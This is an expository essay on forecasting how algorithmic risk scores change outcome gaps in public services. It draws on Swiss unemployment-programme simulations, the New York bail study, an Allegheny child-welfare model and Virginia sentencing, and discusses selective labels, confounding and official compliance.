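Zezulka and Genin tested their approach on the records of 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assign programmes differently. This and the exclusions described above left 64,296 people. They trained models on half of the records and ran the simulation on the other half, a test set of 32,148 people.

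Most people in the test set had been on no programme (23,785) or a job search programme (5,868). Only 423 had gone into vocational training and 446 into computer courses.

The researchers first estimated what would happen to each person in each programme by combining a model that predicts the person's outcome there with one that predicts their chance of being sent there. For people who took the programme, the method corrects the predicted outcome by adding the prediction error divided by that chance. Suppose a woman has a predicted 50 per cent risk of long-term unemployment after vocational training, and caseworkers send 5 per cent of people like her there. If she goes and becomes long-term unemployed, her corrected value is 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.05 = 10.5. No probability can be that high, but she also represents about 19 similar people who did not go, and averaging over many people brings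 the figures back into a sensible range. The method tolerates an error in one of the two models, but when few people took a programme, a handful of very large corrections can dominate the result.

On these estimates, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses lowered it by about 5. Job search programmes raised it by more than 3 percentage points.

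Zezulka and Genin then trained three versions of a risk score: one with no fairness constraint, one constrained for statistical parity between women and men, and one constrained for equal opportunity. All three were right in 64 to 65 per cent of cases. The constraints were not strict, and they overlapped. The score constrained for equal opportunity came closer to statistical parity than the one constrained for parity.

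Each score produced two waiting lists. The Flemish list starts with the people at highest risk and works downwards. The Austrian list ranks only people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk this way, and puts everyone else after them in random order. The simulated office goes down the list and gives each person a programme until the places run out. In one version it picks the programme with the best estimated effect for that person from those with places left, and in another it picks at random. Zezulka and Genin also repeated the simulation with programmes two to five times as large.

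The following results are for the version in which each person gets the best available programme.

| Waiting list and score | Programme sizes | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in 2003 | Actual | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Flemish, no constraint | Actual | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Flemish, equal opportunity | Actual | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
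| Austrian, no constraint | Actual | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 points |
| Flemish, no constraint | Five times | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Flemish, equal opportunity | Five times | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |
| Austrian, no constraint | Five times | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 points |

With the actual programme sizes, the equal opportunity constraint leaves overall long-term unemployment at 38.6 per cent but changes who benefits. The constraint lowers women's scores to make them more like men's, which moves women back in the queue. Compared with the unconstrained score, about 70 more women and 70 fewer men in the test set become long-term unemployed. The constraint harms women more when programmes are larger, because there are more good places to hand out and a position near the front of the queue is worth more.

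The simulation also does not support the Austrian argument that money spent on the highest-risk people is wasted. The Austrian and Flemish lists produce the same overall rates, 38.6 per cent with the actual programmes and 34.6 per cent with the enlarged ones, but the Austrian list produces a slightly wider gap between women and men.

The gap between citizens and non-citizens changes much more, falling from 15.8 points to 9.5 under the Flemish list and 9.7 under the Austrian one. Some changes do not show up in the overall figures. For example, the gap between women and men among unmarried foreigners reverses when the programmes are four or five times as large.

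### How far to trust the small differences

Zezulka and Genin give no uncertainty intervals for their results and acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual estimates. They do report 95 per cent intervals for the average effects of the programmes, but these are implausibly narrow. The interval for vocational training runs from −11.12 to −11.12 points, yet only 858 people in the full sample took that training, and the standard error of their long-term unemployment rate alone is about 1.5 points. The reported intervals probably measure the precision of the average of 32,148 predictions rather than how far those predictions are from the truth.

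The recorded gap of 3.9 points has a margin of roughly 1.1 points either way, if the test set is treated as a random sample. Much of that error cancels when two waiting lists are compared on the same people, but errors in the estimated programme effects may not. The difference between the Flemish gap of 3.2 points and the Austrian gap of 3.4 comes down to a few dozen people, as does the increase from 3.9 points in 2003 to 4.1 under the equal opportunity constraint. Neither difference should influence a decision. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 points with enlarged programmes is firmer, though it depends on vocational training working as well for 2,115 people as it did for 423.

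The overall improvement deserves more suspicion than it has received. A fall from 41.4 to 38.6 per cent means about 900 fewer long-term unemployed people, with no extra programme places. On the average effects alone, reassigning people could account for at most about 200 of them, by keeping everyone out of the job search and employment programmes. The other 700 depend on how well the model predicts which programme suits which person. Choosing the programme with the best estimated effect for each person tends to select overestimates, and the simulation uses those same estimates to predict the result. The simulation also compares predicted outcomes under the new rules with recorded outcomes under the old practice, so a general error in the predictions would look like a benefit of the policy.

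*From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) uses more recent Swiss data, on people who became eligible for unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2015. For Swiss citizens and permanent residents, training courses (a category that includes language and computer courses) had no significant effect on employment in the third year after the start. Over the three years together, these participants worked about two months less than similar people without a programme. People with temporary residence permits gained about half a month of work in the third year. These results do not contradict the older ones outright, because Mascolo and colleagues count months in work while Zezulka and Genin count unbroken years of unemployment. But an agency planning a system today could not assume that a computer course still lowers the risk by 11 points.

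Mascolo and colleagues also looked for better ways to match people with programmes, and tested them on data they had held back. Simple allocation rules did no better than the caseworkers when each programme kept its existing share of participants. Rules that changed those shares by moving more people into temporary wage subsidies, which top up the pay of those who accept a job that pays less than their benefits, increased employment in the third year by up to half a month.

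*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses German employment records to compare the value of extra places with the value of better predictions. Most of the benefit from prediction came from data on a person's past dealings with the employment agency. Once the office had those data, it did better to spend its money on places than on more data, assuming that each further set of data cost as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points. The measure counts the people at risk whom the office reaches, not how many of them find work. Still, the result agrees with the Swiss simulation, in which the size of the programmes mattered far more than the choice of waiting list.

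#### Could caseworkers do worse than random?

Zezulka and Genin present their two ways of picking a programme as limits on what caseworkers might do with the scores. The upper limit is choosing the best programme for each person, and the lower limit is choosing at random. With random choice and the actual programme sizes, the unconstrained Flemish list gives an overall rate of 40.0 per cent and a gap of 3.6 points.

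The upper limit is sound if the estimated effects are right, but caseworkers could do worse than the lower one, which assumes random matching. Suppose a vocational course and a computer course each have one place. The vocational course would lower Anna's risk by 20 points and do nothing for Ben, and the computer course would do the reverse. The best match lowers their average risk by 20 points and a random match lowers it by 10 on average, while a caseworker who gets both wrong doesn't lower it at all. A caseworker might do this without any ill will, by sending people to the course they ask for, or by filling computer courses with people who already know how to use a computer because they are the easiest to persuade.

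Random choice is better seen as a plausible middle case. Zezulka and Genin cite studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which caseworkers' assignments were about as good as random. Mascolo and colleagues found that the Swiss assignments were slightly better than random for most programmes, but not significantly so. Caseworkers could still do worse than random in a particular office or for a particular group. Both of the supposed limits also assume that caseworkers follow the waiting list.

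#### The Flemish and Austrian rules in practice

The two simulated lists also only loosely resemble the systems they are named after. The Flemish system sets the order of first contact, which the simulation treats as priority for a place. The simulation's scores predict a full year of unemployment instead of six months, and they include sex and citizenship, while the Flemish model has dropped sensitive attributes for privacy reasons.

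The simulation differs more from the real design in the Austrian case. The simulated middle group always contains 40 per cent of jobseekers, but the real design used fixed thresholds, so the size of its middle group would have depended on who registered.

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Austrian model for young adults from its published coefficients and applied it to 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, holding back 30 per cent of them for the test. The rules barred the service from putting people of this age in the lowest group, so the model only had to separate those with good prospects, who would get less support, from the rest. It misclassified about a third of them. It correctly identified only 15 per cent of those who found work, so most young people would have remained eligible for support.

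The model was 19 percentage points more likely to put young women than young men in the group with good prospects, and young women in this sample did find work more often. This was a surprise because critics of the Austrian system had objected that it marked women down, which the model does. Young women would therefore have been more likely to miss out on support, including some who needed it. The test covers only about 200 people in one city and provides no evidence about older women. It does show why an agency that adopts another country's rule cannot also reuse that country's forecast. The agency has to put the profiles of its own jobseekers into the formula.

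### Searching for the best allocation directly

Zezulka and Genin end by wondering whether risk scores are "an unnecessary detour". If an agency can estimate how much each programme helps each kind of person, it can look for the allocation with the best results without first ranking people by risk. They took the idea from Körtner and Bach, who in 2023 proposed a way to allocate programmes that gives weight to inequality as well as average success.

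*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* applies such a search to Swiss records. It starts from a hypothetical case in which women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. Maximising employment would mean sending all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses, which many people would consider unfair. The method first adjusts the data to remove the connection between sensitive attributes, such as sex, and the characteristics that the rule may use. It then searches for a short series of yes-or-no questions that assigns people to programmes, and translates the questions back into the original characteristics so that a caseworker can read them. Average employment was only slightly lower as a result, but some individuals gained and others lost. Most of them had a weaker attachment to the labour market, so the method largely redistributed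 help within that group.

This kind of fairness concerns access to programmes, but equal access can still leave a wide gap in outcomes, as today's practice does in the imaginary office. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) therefore treats equal access and equal outcomes as separate aims, and looks for rules that do well on both while keeping average outcomes high.

A simpler approach is to limit the size of the gap. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines a policy as fair if the difference between two groups' average scores after deployment is no larger than a chosen limit, and then looks for the most useful policy within that limit. An employment office could limit its outcome gap in the same way. With a limit of 5 points, the imaginary office could adopt the new rule but could not keep its present one. Choosing 5 rather than 4 is a political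 decision that can't be settled by calculation.

Direct methods are still subject to the five conditions. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) reviews the economic theory behind these methods and notes that its guarantees often rest on unconfoundedness and overlap. The usual versions also assume that the people to whom the policy will apply resemble those who supplied the data. Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers how well a method would do on average over many samples, not the particular recommendation an agency gets from its one set of records.

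*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) analyses what happens when that resemblance is lost because people respond to the decisions. Its model starts with a set of policies that each offer the best available compromise between performance and fairness in the old data. Deployment changes the population, and with it the performance and fairness of every policy. An agency that picked its preferred compromise from past results could therefore end up with a policy that is worse than another on both measures.

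## What the agency's records leave out

Two of the three numbers in the formula for a future outcome gap come from the agency's own records, which officials made while running a service. These records can mislead a forecaster. They may include outcomes only for people who received one particular decision, or omit the reasons for that decision. They may record a stand-in for the event that matters, or cover too few members of a group to support any estimate for it.

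### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular past decision. A court learns whether a defendant turns up for trial only if a judge releases her, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. An employment office has fuller records, because it can see who is still unemployed after a year whether or not they took a course, but it sees only one of each person's two potential outcomes, with the course or without it.

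How much the gaps in an agency's records distort a projection depends on how the new system would change decisions. If a court plans to jail a kind of defendant whom judges used to release, it can check its records for what such people did while free. It has no such records for defendants whom judges used to jail, so if it plans to release them, the forecaster has to estimate what they would do from other people's outcomes.

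One remedy is to give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here, even when the records contain everything the judges knew. If judges always jailed people with a certain history, no released defendants with that history exist to be given extra weight.

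### The New York bail projection

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in estimating what would happen if New York City's judges followed a model that ranks defendants by risk. Under state law, judges at bail hearings are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the model predicts that. The working-paper version (2017) analyses 554,689 cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear.

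The judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have made mistakes, or they may have been reluctant to jail anyone.

The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so both kinds see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the defendants released by the lenient judges and used the model to select more of them for jail, starting with the riskiest, until the release rate matched that of the stricter group. The stricter judges had 9.9 per cent fewer failures to appear than the lenient ones. The model's selections would have produced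 20.1 per cent fewer, with the same number of people in jail. This step, called contraction, doesn't require inferring outcomes from other defendants, because everyone the model selected from had been released.

A full ranking would also release people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assigned them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This gave the study's headline results of 24.7 per cent fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail with no increase in failures to appear.

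The researchers then tested how much the result depended on the borrowed outcomes. They left these outcomes unchanged up to the share of defendants that the most lenient judges release, and assumed a higher risk for anyone released beyond that share. According to the working paper, the reduction in failures to appear would be 21.2 per cent if these extra people were twice as likely to fail to appear as the model predicted, and 14.4 per cent if all of them failed to appear. The 14.4 per cent figure looks too high, because the failure rates printed in the paper are 10.5 per cent under the ranking and 11.3 per cent under the judges. Those rates imply a reduction of only about 7.5 per cent, which is still a gain but much smaller than the headline figure.

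#### Who would have been in jail

According to the published abstract, these gains are possible "while simultaneously reducing racial disparities", but this is true only of versions in which the researchers added a rule about race. The number of people in jail is the same in every row below.

| Release rule | Black share of jail population | Black or Hispanic share | Fewer failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
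| Judges | 57.3% | 88.9% | – |
| Model's ranking | 59.8% | 90.1% | 24.7% |
| Ranking, with the judges' racial mix | 57.3% | 88.9% | 24.6% |
| Ranking, with equal release rates | 48.8% | 82.0% | 23.0% |

The shares imply that judges jailed about 31 per cent of Black defendants and 16 per cent of those who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The plain ranking would widen this gap from about 15 points to about 18. Kleinberg and colleagues call the change in the racial mix very small given the sampling variability, but the standard error of the Black share is only 0.3 points, so a rise of 2.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal release rates would close the gap and give up little of the benefit.

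These racial shares are more certain than the headline results in one respect, because they can be calculated from the ranking alone, without guessing how jailed people would have behaved. They do require judges to follow the ranking in every case, an assumption the researchers made to measure the potential gain.

#### Objections to the bail study

The main objection is that judges see things in court that the data leave out. Suppose they jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the data do not mention tattoos. The young defendants they release then have no tattoos, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues, who give this example, reply with a second model that imitates the judges' usual decisions using only the recorded facts. Jailing people in this model's order worked better than the judges' real decisions, so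 whatever else the judges noticed seems to have misled them on average, though it may still have helped in particular cases.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, object that the study's method gives a single answer when the data allow a range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction "heuristic" and sets out formal conditions for using differences between decision-makers.

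Evidence from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, contrasts with the evidence from New York. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a judge received a risk tool's recommendations in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions, and following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes about failure to appear and new violent crime. Random assignment also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Nobody can count the people given cash bail who would have behaved well without it. But the total number of people who would behave well is the same, on average, with and without the tool, so this unknown cancels out in the difference between the two error rates.

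The Wisconsin tool is a simple points scale based on nine factors, while the New York projection used a more flexible model, so the Wisconsin result doesn't refute the projection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review such research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results and that effects in real courts have been modest at most.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

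The tattoo is an unmeasured confounder, meaning that it influenced both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the records. The jobseekers' keenness in the imaginary employment office is another. Two quite different situations would produce the same records for that office.

| High-risk jobseekers | Caseworkers picked people at random | Caseworkers picked the keenest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: recorded long-term unemployment | 45% | 45% |
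| Untrained: recorded long-term unemployment | 60% | 60% |
| Trained people, had they not been trained | 60% | 50% |
| Untrained people, had they been trained | 45% | 55% |
| Effect of the course | 15 points | 5 points |
| **Whole office under the new rule** | | |
| Long-term unemployment | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Gap between women and men | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |

If caseworkers picked the keenest, the new rule leaves overall long-term unemployment exactly where it is today, at 43.0 per cent.

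More records of the same kind cannot settle which column is true. With 2 million jobseekers instead of 2,000, the office would know the first two rows almost perfectly, but those rows are identical in both columns. The two rows that differ describe things that never happened. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes identification problems as those that remain even when the sample grows without limit, and notes that they are often a bigger difficulty than statistical imprecision. The office needs a different kind of information, which it could get by having caseworkers note how keen each person is before deciding, or by assigning some places by lottery.

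#### Predicting risk without the intervention

A counterfactual risk assessment predicts what would happen to someone under one specified decision, usually no intervention. An ordinary model predicts outcomes under officials' past practices, so it gives low risk scores to the kinds of people those officials helped successfully.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of model on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners decide whether to investigate a family, and the models predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. The researchers trained the counterfactual model on calls that nobody had investigated. They tested it on all calls, using the same kind of double correction as the Swiss simulation to estimate what would have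 happened without an investigation.

The ordinary model underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had protected. If screeners had used it to choose which half of the calls to investigate, the same share as now, they would have dismissed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home. The counterfactual model would have selected 73 per cent of those cases.

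The choice of model also affected the apparent racial bias. When the researchers compared predictions with recorded outcomes, the counterfactual model seemed more reliable for one race than the other. But screeners had investigated Black families more often, and the investigations had reduced their recorded risk. After the researchers corrected for this, the model's predictions were about equally reliable for both races. Coston and colleagues also show that equalizing a standard fairness metric across groups can increase the disparity in its counterfactual version.

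The method still requires unconfoundedness. Coston and colleagues call this assumption untestable, but they think it is reasonable for the hotline because the data include most of what screeners use. The method would give the wrong risk for the imaginary office if caseworkers picked the keenest people for training. The high-risk group's true risk without training would be 58 per cent, but a counterfactual model fitted to people who were not trained would estimate it at 60 per cent.

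### Reporting a range

A forecaster who cannot rule out hidden reasons should report a range. The widest range is the worst-case bound, which assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. Of every 100 high-risk people in the imaginary office, 20 took the course and 9 of them became long-term unemployed. If the other 80 had also taken it, anywhere from none to all of them might have become long-term unemployed, so the long-term unemployment rate would be between 9 and 89 per cent. By the same reasoning, the rate would be between 48 and 68 per cent if nobody took the course. The new rule trains 40 per cent of high-risk people at random, which gives a rate between 32.4 and 76.4 per cent.

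For low-risk people, who will get no training, the range is 24 to 44 per cent. Together, these figures allow any gap from 36 points in men's favour to 28 points in women's. That range is too wide for any agency to base a policy on, but it shows how much of the precise forecast comes from assumptions.

A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how wrong the borrowed rates can be. Rambachan and colleagues limit how much the rates can differ between people who received a decision and people with the same profile who did not. In the imaginary office, a limit of 10 points means that high-risk people who missed the course could have had a rate of 35 to 55 per cent if they had taken it, rather than exactly 45.

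| Largest difference allowed | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap, if the error is the same for both sexes | Gap, if the errors can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 44.4% | 39.6% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 points | 42.7–46.1% | 38.1–41.1% | 4.2 to 5.4 | 1.6 to 8.0 |
| 10 points | 41.0–47.8% | 36.6–42.6% | 3.5 to 6.1 | −1.6 to 11.2 |
| No limit | 29.0–63.4% | 27.4–57.0% | −2.3 to 10.5 | −27.9 to 36.1 |

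The most useful number to report is the breakdown level, the point at which the conclusion could fail. If the error is the same for women and men, the gap is sure to fall below today's 5.6 points as long as the difference stays under 6.25 points. If the errors can differ, that limit is only 1.25 points. The forecaster should therefore ask whether caseworkers judged women and men by the same unwritten standards, since they may have looked for keenness in men and reliable childcare in women. She can also leave a recorded factor such as schooling out of the calculation and see how far the rates move, which gives some idea of the effect an unrecorded factor might have.

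Rambachan and colleagues apply this to personal loans at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignores hidden reasons, the credit score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They report how strong those reasons would have to be for the difference to disappear, and leave readers to judge whether that is plausible.

#### Newer methods

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses another kind of limit, which caps how much hidden reasons could change the odds of getting a decision. If the records give a jobseeker a 20 per cent chance of a course, a limit of two means the odds could at most double or halve, so her real chance was between 11 and 33 per cent. The method then searches for a decision rule that does well even in the worst case within the limit. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) uses people's recorded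 characteristics to estimate bounds, and applies the method to enrolment in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Differences between officials can also help when outcomes are missing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses differences between judges in New York to measure racial discrimination by bail algorithms. The technique requires something that influences the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, such as which judge is on duty. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tests a method of this kind on simulated data. Standard methods chose the best option for 78 to 93 per cent of people when there was no hidden confounding, but got worse quickly as confounding grew. The tested method's bounds widened but stayed valid. An employment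 office could try this only if it assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random and some caseworkers offer courses more freely than others.

An agency can sometimes make a decision without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to test whether any possible values of those outcomes would make an existing algorithm the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness. If none would, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the values are. The proof is for statistical parity, so fairness here concerns who receives a decision and not what happens to them afterwards. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. An agency that can afford to follow up only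 a few hundred people could use a similar ranking to choose them.

### Labels that stand for something else

Even if an agency's records include an outcome for every case, it may be the wrong outcome. It may be a proxy label, which is a recorded event used in place of one the agency cannot observe. For example, an agency may use "was investigated" as a proxy for "did wrong".

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claimants, of whom 50 are claiming wrongly. Inspectors check a random 30 per cent of claimants in the first district and 10 per cent in the second, so they find 15 wrongful claims in the first and 5 in the second. A model trained on either these findings or the record of who was investigated will wrongly rate the first district as three times as risky. A projection using either label would then treat extra inspections there as a response to greater wrongdoing. Amsterdam had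 a similar labelling problem when it built a model to select welfare applications for checks.

Employment records have a similar weakness if they count everyone who leaves the unemployment register as a success. If 50 of the 1,000 women in the imaginary office left the register to care for relatives and did not find a job, the share of women without work after a year is 50.8 per cent, not the recorded 45.8. If no men left for such reasons, the gap between women and men is 10.6 points, nearly twice the recorded gap.

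*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites a well-known case in which a poor choice of label created racial disparities in access to health care. The tool predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill.

The New York data show that the choice of label changes who would be jailed and how much each outcome would fall, even when both outcomes are of real interest. With the number of people in jail held constant, a model trained on failure to appear would reduce arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent. A model trained on those arrests would reduce them by 57.3 per cent, but would reduce failures to appear by only 3.4 per cent.

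An agency may also have to choose between a label that is close to what it cares about and one that it has for everybody. Coston and colleagues could not use a child's removal from home as their outcome, because it is recorded only for families under investigation. New hotline reports are tracked for all families, but they depend partly on who notices a family and decides to call. The sensitivity analysis described above does not cover this problem unless the forecaster adds a separate allowance for errors in the label. She could base that allowance on a random sample of cases checked by hand.

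### Small and missing groups

Kern and colleagues found that models of German jobseekers could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable subgroups even when they performed well on average. Such problems are hard to detect in small groups. If the imaginary office has records of 30 disabled high-risk people, and three of the six who took the course became long-term unemployed, the rate is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 88 per cent. An agency can narrow the interval by combining records from several years or offices, though it needs about four times as many people to halve the margin of error. People who never apply or register are a harder problem, because a margin of error calculated from the records doesn't account for them.

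The law limits the data that an agency can hold on some of these groups. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, ethnic origin and health (which covers most information about disability) are special categories of data, which an agency may process only if an exception applies. The exceptions include laws that allow processing for statistics or for a substantial public interest. They also include explicit consent, but a benefits office can seldom rely on it because claimants may not feel free to refuse. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so they are easier to use, but nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity because it misses citizens from minorities.

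As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use AI systems, so an agency that buys its model can rely on it too. The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The agency must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

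It is less clear whether the permission covers a projection. Comparing a model's error rates for different ethnic groups is plainly a bias check. Forecasting those groups' unemployment rates a year later goes further, although an agency could argue that it needs the forecast to find out whether the system would discriminate unlawfully. The duty to delete is also a problem, because the agency would need the same information about people's groups to check the forecast after launch.

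An agency can use such data to check a model's results without giving the data to the model. The New York researchers did not give their model the defendants' race, and could report results by race only because the court data included it. But Article 4a does not require an agency to collect any data. An agency that has never asked jobseekers about ethnicity or disability would have to start asking at least a year before it could calculate one-year outcomes for each group, and the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

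## How officials use the system

The future allocation, P_post(d | a, x), is the only one of the three numbers in the formula for a future outcome gap that the forecaster cannot get from the agency's records. In most agencies an official looks at the score and then decides, so the forecaster has to make an assumption about how officials will behave.

### What a projection can assume

Under full compliance, officials do what the score recommends in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed this about New York's judges. Under partial compliance, officials follow the score in a fixed share of cases and otherwise decide as they did before. Under selective override, that share differs between groups or profiles. One equation covers all of these:

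P_post(d | a, x) = q(a, x) × R(d | x) + (1 − q(a, x)) × P_pre(d | a, x)

R is the allocation the system recommends, P_pre is the old allocation, and q is the share of cases in which the score replaces the old way of deciding. Full compliance means q is 1 for everyone.

In the imaginary office with 2,000 jobseekers, 600 of the 1,000 women and 400 of the 1,000 men are high-risk. The office has 400 training places, and training lowers the risk of long-term unemployment by 15 percentage points for high-risk people and 5 percentage points for low-risk people.

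| What caseworkers do | Places for women | Places for men | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 200 | 200 | 45.8% | 40.2% | 5.6 points |
| Follow it in every case | 240 | 160 | 44.4% | 39.6% | 4.8 points |
| Follow it for half of the places | 220 | 180 | 45.1% | 39.9% | 5.2 points |
| Follow it for men only | 200 | 200 | 45.8% | 39.0% | 6.8 points |
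| Follow it for women only | 200 | 200 | 45.0% | 40.2% | 4.8 points |
| Follow it, but reserve 200 places for each sex | 200 | 200 | 45.0% | 39.0% | 6.0 points |

If caseworkers follow the score for men but keep the old allocation for women, the gap grows to 6.8 points instead of shrinking to the forecast 4.8. Men still get 200 places, but these now all go to high-risk men, who gain the most from them, while women's places are still spread over both profiles. The forecaster also has to check that the number of places assigned matches the number available. If the caseworkers had trained only 40 per cent of the high-risk men, as the rule recommends, 40 places would have stayed empty and the gap would have been 6.2 points.

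If caseworkers follow the score only for women, the gap is 4.8 points, the same as under full compliance, but both sexes do worse. An agency that checked only the gap a year later would wrongly conclude that its caseworkers had fully complied.

Dividing the places equally between men and women widens the gap beyond today's 5.6 points, because 200 places are enough for half of the high-risk men but only a third of the high-risk women. The forecast improvement therefore depends on whether caseworkers are willing to move 40 places from men to women.

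A forecaster can calculate the extremes without knowing anything about the caseworkers. The gap would be zero if all 400 places went to high-risk women and 12 points if they all went to high-risk men. If caseworkers follow the rule for at least half of the places, the range narrows to between 2.4 and 8.4 points. That range still includes gaps well above today's, so the agency needs evidence about how officials respond to scores.

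### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began to use a risk score when sentencing people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, so its sentencing commission set a cutoff that picked out the 25 per cent with the lowest risk. For these defendants, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

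Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared judges' actual decisions with a simulation in which judges strictly followed the algorithm's recommendations. Following them strictly would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. In practice, the researchers detected no reduction in incarceration and no gain in public safety.

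The working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), explains how this happened. Judges diverted 44 per cent of the defendants whom the score recommended for diversion and 16 per cent of the others. The 44 per cent figure is a poor estimate of q because judges would have diverted some of these defendants anyway. To isolate the score's influence, the researchers compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who were otherwise similar. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

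Judges also seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning. The designers had meant the score only to make sentences more lenient, but harsher sentences for other defendants offset the leniency shown to low-scoring ones, and total incarceration stayed the same. Some courts skipped the procedure altogether. About 30 per cent of the defendants who appeared eligible had no score, partly because the researchers defined eligibility too broadly and partly because court staff never filled in the form.

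#### Young defendants

The simulation differed most from reality for defendants under 23. Youth adds many points to the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally seen it as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully complied, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by 4. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a young defendant than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence.

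"Full compliance" is ambiguous because someone has to decide which sentence counts as complying. The article's *Online Appendix* (2023) applies four definitions to about 60,000 felony cases. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance of incarceration.

| Simulated sentences | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black defendants relative to others |
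|---|---|---|---|
| No jail for low-risk people; others keep their real sentences | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| The same, but 12 months in jail for low-risk people who faced prison | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As in the row above, but others get the average sentence for their score and guideline | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| No jail for low-risk people; others get the average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

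The disadvantage to young people appears under every definition. The overall effect on incarceration ranges from a large fall to a rise. The rise is probably an artefact, because an average of several sentences is almost never zero, so nearly everyone above the cutoff goes to jail in the simulation for at least a short time. The estimates for Black defendants change sign from one definition to another, and none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

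#### Race, and a result in the opposite direction

Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, though their estimates could not rule out a relative increase of 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts where the score had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

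In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Yet afterwards, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

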